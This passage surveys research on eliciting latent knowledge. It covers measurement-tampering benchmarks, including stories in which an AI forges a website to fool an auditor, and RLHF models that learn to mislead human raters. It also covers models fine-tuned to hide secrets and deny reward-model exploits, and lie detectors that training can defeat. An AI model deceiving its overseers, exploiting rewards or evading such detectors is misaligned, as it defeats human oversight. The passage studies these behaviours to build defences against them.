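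Burns and colleagues also tried something like the sequence of reporters that several ELK prizewinners had proposed. They passed labels up through two models of intermediate size before training the largest one. This helped with chess, helped a little in early tests on language tasks, and did not help with predicting ChatGPT preferences.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" describes two ways its experiments, in which small models supervise large ones, differ from humans supervising future systems. A large language model has probably never needed to represent how a small one makes mistakes, whereas a future system will probably represent human behavior in detail, so imitation may be much easier for it to learn. The large language models had also learned from text by people who could do the tasks well. The image experiment avoids this second problem because its student had seen no human labels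 beforehand, but the mistakes of its supervisor, AlexNet, still differ from human ones.

### Which mistakes a student inherits

Initial experiments by Burns and colleagues suggested that students recover more when the supervisor's mistakes are hard to imitate. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a precise version of this for linear students, which can represent some patterns and not others. In the simplest case, the supervisor's error e splits into a part that the student can represent, e₁, and a part that it can't, e₂. If A is the squared error that the student would make even with perfect labels, then

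- supervisor's squared error = ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖²
- student's squared error = A + ‖e₁‖²

The student reproduces all of the first part and filters out the second. It beats its supervisor when ‖e₂‖² is larger than A. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other because the supervisors' largest errors lie in different places.

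If a reporter is built on a powerful predictor that models people well enough to represent all their mistakes, e₂ is zero and none of those mistakes are filtered out. Yudkowsky makes the same point with the banana peel. Linear students are far simpler than language models, though, and the theorem applies to students that fit their labels as well as they can.

Li and Cai also show that unlabeled data may not be enough to tell whether a student will improve on its supervisor. They construct two worlds that look identical to anyone without true labels. Training on the same supervisor's answers increases the squared error by 1 in one world and reduces it by 3 in the other. A limited number of true labels can show whether the student will improve, but the owner has no true labels for thefts that nobody can detect.

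Other work since 2023 has explained some of the gains without removing the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines 12 pairs of weak and strong open models on 15 language tasks and investigates complementary knowledge, meaning that each model knows things the other doesn't, as a cause of the gains. Li and Cai cite it as evidence that the gains depend on complementary knowledge as well as on the supervisor's accuracy. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective, and warns against training the student for too long. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies systematic biases in the supervisor and the data, which earlier studies had mostly left out, and proposes retraining the student on the examples it is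 most confident about. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), students of weak supervisors still perform worse than models trained on true labels.

### Tampered measurements

Unlike weak-to-strong experiments, the four datasets in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) include cases where someone has tampered with the evidence. One dataset, modeled on the SmartVault, consists of short Python programs in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a vault containing a diamond. Three measurements then check the vault's contents for shine, hardness and the word "Diamond" in a printed description. In one program, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector has already rewritten the code for the other two measurements, so all three wrongly indicate that the diamond is there.

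The training data includes 5,000 trusted examples, made from simple actions that never tamper with the measurements, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10 percent are fakes like the one above. Methods have access to the measurements but never to the true outcomes, and must rank real successes above fakes. The experimenters wrote the tampering into the programs themselves, so the benchmark tests whether a model can be trained to report tampering, not whether training makes models tamper.

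Training on the untrusted measurements teaches a model mistaken labels, because faked successes get the same labels as real ones. Training only on the trusted examples corresponds to ARC's case of perfect labels on easy questions. On the vault programs, four methods more elaborate than these two outperformed both, but none did as well as a model trained on the correct labels.

The clearest failure to generalize from correct labels came from a dataset of stories in which an AI system has to make a certain profit by a deadline. An auditor then consults the bank's website, calls the bank and analyzes the transactions. In some stories the system plans to deceive the auditor, for instance with a forged website. GPT-4 wrote the stories and also decided what the auditor would find and whether the money would really be there, so "truth" here means GPT-4's opinion.

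A probe trained on this opinion separated real from faked success almost perfectly, so lack of ability doesn't explain why probes trained only on the trusted stories failed. Those probes scored well below 0.5, meaning they usually ranked fakes above real successes, even though every trusted label was correct. Theorem 5.2 allows for this kind of failure, but the result doesn't show that the probes were simulating an auditor. They may have learned some other feature that fakes happened to share with the trusted successes.

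In the most realistic dataset, the task is to judge whether a program is correct, given the results of some test cases. Even models trained on correct labels did poorly on it, and no method came close to closing the gap between the simple approaches and those models. The models' lack of ability is therefore a serious alternative explanation for these results. On the other datasets, the more successful methods mostly relied on the model's internal activations.

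### Raters with three minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human raters to study whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes answers better or only more convincing. RLHF usually trains one model to predict people's ratings, then trains a language model to earn high predicted ratings.

The study used two tasks with 250 questions each. For question answering, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, who could read the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For programming, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder wrote Python programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

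The training reward could miss the same kinds of errors as the raters. For question answering, the reward came from models of human judgments, one trained on ratings for this task and one on general preferences between chatbot responses. For programming, a program had to pass only the two easiest tests to earn the reward, because raters in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program.

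After training, the share of answers that raters approved rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points across the three settings, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The raters also made more mistakes. The last column below covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
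|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

When answering questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its programs became harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the raters wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model was correct more often and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This comparison indicates that the training signal was at fault, and suggests that better labels would have helped.

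Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found major bugs. They report that the question-answering training setup cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples lacked the information needed to determine the answer. In most of those examples, the model had no knowledge to withhold. It could hardly learn to be right, so it could earn more reward only by becoming more persuasive.

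A rerun of the setting with the general reward used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and some small changes to make the setup more realistic. The misleading behavior disappeared, but the model still learned little of use. After the bugs were also fixed, the result reversed, and training appeared to make the model's answers much more accurate. The original finding for that setting therefore looks like a product of missing information, and the other question-answering result is doubtful for the same reason.

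The programming result is better evidence that models learn to exploit gaps in a reward, but Chandna and colleagues did not rerun it. Even if it holds, it does not show that the model represented its programs as faulty, because code that passes simple tests earns the reward whether or not the model represents the bug. Chandna and colleagues say they do not question the general claim that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

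## Experiments that read answers from a model's internal states

A model that gives the evaluator's answer may still represent the true one, as the predictor does in ARC's argument. Experiments that score only a model's answers can't show whether it does. Other researchers have therefore trained models to give false answers, then looked for the true ones in the models' activations, the numbers each layer of a network computes on the way to its output. A method that solves ELK would have to find the true answers without labels for the hard cases.

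### Alice's answers and Bob's

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name is "Bob". They used eight open models and 12 sets of binary questions, producing 96 quirky models. Bob's mistakes follow simple rules. For example, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, and he judges a city to be a regional capital if it is the largest in its region. With Bob's name in the prompt, the model is a crude evaluation simulator, because it gives the answer that a particular bad judge would give.

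The researchers trained probes on prompts that mention Alice, where the model's output is correct. Such a probe could learn to report either the truth or whatever the model is about to say, and Mallen and colleagues point out that the training data does not determine which. This is again the choice between two reporters, and testing the probe on prompts that mention Bob shows which one it has learned.

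Most of the probes' outputs matched the truth. The best method recovered 89 percent of the performance gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The gap was then between an AUROC of 0.53, for a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and 0.87, for one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best probe scored 0.79, recovering 75 percent of this gap.

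Probes on middle layers usually reported the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output and gave Bob's answer. The same labels could therefore produce either kind of reporter. Mallen and colleagues suggest choosing the earliest layer where a probe gets at least 95 percent of the best above-chance score on questions like those in training. This rule needs no labels for Bob's prompts, and it serves the purpose ARC intended for a regularizer.

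Two controls help interpret these scores. When the researchers trained a probe on correct labels for Bob's prompts, it scored 0.862 on the final layer, compared with 0.867 for Alice's, so the truth was almost as easy to read when the model gave a false answer. They also generated ten million probes with random weights, using Alice's easy questions only to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true". Some of these probes separated true from false fairly well, so a moderately good score is weak evidence that training found anything special.

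Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect that something was wrong without finding the right answer. They recorded how probes on all layers responded to Alice's easy questions and flagged any question that produced an unusual pattern. The best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95. A reliable detector would give the vault's owner enough reason to reject a plan.

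However, the same fine-tuning put unusual pressure on the models to represent the truth, because it rewarded them for correct answers whenever Alice's name appeared. A reporter trained only on the labels of fooled people would get no such reward. The models in the measurement-tampering benchmarks weren't fine-tuned on the truth either, which may be one reason that probes failed on some of the benchmarks. The hard questions were hard only by a chosen measure, such as the size of the numbers in a sum. The experimenters had to know the answers to score the probes, so the test can't show how a probe would do on questions that nobody can answer.

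### Looking for consistency instead of labels

A probe that needs no labels could learn directly from the hard cases. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed one called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The method turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. The most obvious difference between them is the last word, so the method subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then assigns each statement a probability of being true. If p⁺ is the probability for "Yes" and p⁻ the probability for "No", the loss for one question is

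[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

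The top two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers. The method finds a scale but doesn't determine which end is "true", and in their evaluation Burns and colleagues used whichever end gave the higher accuracy.

CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers after a correction for bias toward one answer. A probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7 percent. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with incorrectly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. CCS's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent, so the probe was using information that the false examples had not disrupted.

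### Banana, shed and another speaker's opinion

The loss doesn't depend on which answers are true. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that for any division of questions into two groups, there is a probe that separates the groups and has zero loss. If h(q) is 1 for questions in one group and 0 for the rest, the probe is p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q). The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The questions could be divided by whether the answer is true or false, or by whether the question has an odd or even number of letters.

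The proof does not show that a linear probe can represent every such division or that training would find it. As with ARC's two reporters, inductive bias determines which of the solutions with equal loss training finds. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments to find out what the probes learn in practice.

Researchers took film reviews and added the word "Banana" to half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the other half. CCS and two other unsupervised methods had previously been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones. With the words added, their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. The two other methods now separated "Banana" from "Shed", and so did CCS in many runs that differed only in the probe's random starting values. A probe trained with correct labels could still read the review's sentiment from the activations, but the added word was more prominent.

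Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the random words with an opinion. Each prompt said that Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. This looks very much like a human simulator, but the researchers give another explanation. The prompt contains Alice's verdict followed by the answer under test, so the probe may only have detected whether the two words matched. A feature that detects a match also satisfies the loss, and it doesn't need to represent what anyone believes.

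A subtler version of the experiment did not state Alice's verdict. Examples at the start of the prompt showed her identifying the topics of texts correctly, except for texts about companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. For new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer.

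According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann found in *Still no lie detector for language models* (2023) that CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that a method has identified the truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the subtraction step as the weak point. This step removes the most prominent difference between the statements in a pair. The method then relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge, which it may not be.

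The quirky models allow a direct comparison between CCS and probes trained with labels. The table below gives results for Bob's hardest questions. The clustering method uses the direction in which the differences between paired statements vary most, without regard to consistency.

| Method | Training questions | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with labels, on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
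| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Clustering | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS | All questions | 15% |
| Clustering | All questions | 36% |

Training CCS on unlabeled hard cases made its results much worse, although learning from such cases was supposed to be its advantage. Probes from both unsupervised methods rarely switched to Bob's answers, however, so Mallen and colleagues suggest looking for a method that uses labels and has the same bias. CCS was also sensitive to wording. When the researchers varied the phrasing of the prompts for Mistral 7B, the share that CCS recovered from easy training questions fell from 67 percent to slightly below zero, while the share for the best probe trained with labels fell only from 87 to 83 percent.

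But labels have not solved the problem of other speakers' opinions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses, which people reviewed. They tested eight probes from earlier work, and many failed to flag the characters' falsehoods. The failures were worst when true and false answers came from the same character. That comparison is fairer because a probe can't tell the answers apart just by recognizing the character's prompt.

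### Secrets planted by fine-tuning

In more recent experiments, the model uses secret information but denies having it. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built three types of model. One gives hints about a secret word without saying it. Another answers as though the user were a woman, or a man, but denies knowing the user's gender. The third follows an instruction written in a simple code in its prompt but won't reveal it.

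A smaller language model acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret. Information from the secret-keeping model's activations generally helped it. The same kind of information from the original model, before fine-tuning, gave almost no help, so the signal came from the planted secret. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues had fine-tuned on a few narrow examples, which left such strong traces that reading the word model's activations seemed unrealistically effective. To make the test fair, they mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations.

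Simple text-based methods worked better than reading the activations. For the gender and coded-instruction models, the auditor succeeded more than 90 percent of the time when the researchers wrote the start of a confession and let the model finish it. Internal methods did worse partly because a model can refuse to reveal a secret without using the secret, so its activations may not contain it. This is less of a concern for the vault's predictor, which has to use its representation of the tampering to forecast the footage.

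*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested a more flexible method on the same types of model. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model under study that has been trained to answer questions about activations in plain English. The researchers rescale the activations to match the oracle's own, insert them at marked places in its prompt, and ask a question such as "What is the secret word?"

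The training data had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about a model's instructions, and some were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the ones that had produced the activations. None of the activations came from a model with a planted secret.

The oracles found the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that reads internal states. For the coded instruction, the figures were 59 and 52 percent. On two of the three types of secret, the oracles did at least as well as the best text-only method. Karvonen and colleagues warn that an oracle often gives an answer when it is guessing, because its training did not teach it to express uncertainty.

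An oracle might also succeed by reconstructing the text that produced the activations and reasoning from that text, much as a human simulator reasons from the footage. To test for this, the researchers fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name, such as "My name is Maria Silva", which doesn't indicate what she likes to eat.

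On open models, accuracy rose from about 5 percent without oracle training to about 14 percent with all of it. With Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35 percent. The oracles were therefore reading a little information beyond the text. The low scores may be partly due to the models they were reading, which could recall the biographies when asked open questions but scored close to chance on yes-or-no versions. The test also included no cases where someone's opinion differed from the facts, so it can't show which of the two an oracle would report.

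### Whether a planted lie hides a belief

Fine-tuning a model to say that the sky is green doesn't guarantee that it still represents the sky as blue. The training may have changed that representation, or the model may have learned to produce the sentence by rote. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, examined seven families of open models with planted falsehoods and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Cywiński and colleagues had checked that their models used their secrets on tasks close to the training data. When Cooney and colleagues tested Cywiński's gender models on unfamiliar tasks, the assumption about the user's gender carried over much less well than it did in models Cooney's team had trained. If a detector fails on such a model, the reason may be that the model has no hidden belief to detect.

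The researchers could look for the hidden belief in the reasoning that their own 13 models write out before answering. When asked to translate a sentence into French, one model reasoned that the user was female and chose feminine endings. When the user asked directly, it reasoned that it knew her gender but should deny knowing it, and then denied it.

The researchers tested three detectors that read activations or the probabilities of particular words. When they prompted the original models to lie, the detectors' median balanced accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing. On models trained to lie, two of the detectors scored 0.50 and 0.52, and the third, a new probe that reads activations after the model has been asked whether it lied, scored 0.65. A language model that reads the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose beliefs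 showed in their reasoning.

Cooney and colleagues recognize that this is circular. To prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers must already be able to detect the lie, so the test can include only lies that are detectable in some setting. The same limit applies to ELK, where the most important falsehoods are those no other method would reveal. Developers who rely on a detector would also have to worry about training that defeats it, which *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) found possible for its own method.

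### A reviewer that learns from another reviewer

In *Split Personality Training* (2026), Dietz, Wale and colleagues taught models to report on themselves. They added a small set of weights that stays off while the model answers a user, so it can't affect the answer. They then switched the weights on, inserted a line asking for an honest review, and had the resulting "honest persona" write one ending in a pass or a fail.

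The main test used a copy of a model that Anthropic had designed for practice audits. It had been trained to exploit invented flaws in a reward model, for instance by mentioning countries' populations for no reason, and to deny doing so. Half of the responses in the test contained such an exploit.

| Reviewer | Exploits detected | Clean responses passed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model without the added weights | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
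| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, reading the responses | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Honest persona, active for the whole conversation | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Honest persona, active only for the review | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

The outside reviewer's 72.2 percent is a better comparison for the persona's 96 percent than the baseline of almost zero that Dietz and colleagues use, because a reviewer that passes everything already scores 50 percent overall on this test. However, only the persona had special training. The written reviews are stronger evidence because the persona often named the invented flaw behind a response, which no outsider could have known. A version trained without any examples related to reward hacking also scored 96.0 percent.

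When the added weights are active for the whole conversation, the model reprocesses its earlier response with altered weights, so its internal states are not quite the ones that produced the response. When they are active only for the review, the persona reads the original states, and its score drops, as the last row shows. The best score is therefore good evidence that the model had learned about the flaws, but weaker evidence that it represented them while it was writing. The vault's owner would need to know what the predictor had represented about one particular plan.

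The persona was also very bad at detecting made-up statistics unless its training covered them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false. In that case, the false statistic is closer to an imitated error than to a lie, and the persona has no hidden truth to report.

The honest persona learned from reviews written by another AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dietz and colleagues warn that if somebody who saw only a response could have written its review, the easiest strategy is to "learn to simulate that external reviewer", which would make the persona an evaluation simulator. They therefore gave Claude extra information by letting it compare responses to a neutral prompt with responses to one designed to cause misbehavior. ARC had similarly suggested that a vault operator label their own tricks. ARC's counterexample to that proposal applies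 here too, because a persona could learn to simulate a reviewer who had seen both prompts.

To try to measure how much of this was going on, the researchers trained one Gemma model on reviews of its own responses and another on reviews of Qwen's responses. When they paired responses with the wrong prompts, accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points for the first model and 4.5 for the second. Gemma had no intentions of its own to report for responses that Qwen wrote, so the researchers attribute the 4.5 points to shortcuts such as judging by the prompt. They attribute the remaining 4.7 points of the first model's drop to knowledge of its own reasoning.

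By this estimate, shortcuts and self-knowledge contributed about equally. Dietz and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction is rough. It assumes that both models relied on shortcuts to the same extent, and it comes from a much smaller model than the one that scored 96 percent. The researchers suggest that future training should hide the response from the persona, which would then have to report what the model had intended to write. But Claude could still supply the reviews, and the persona could still learn to predict them.
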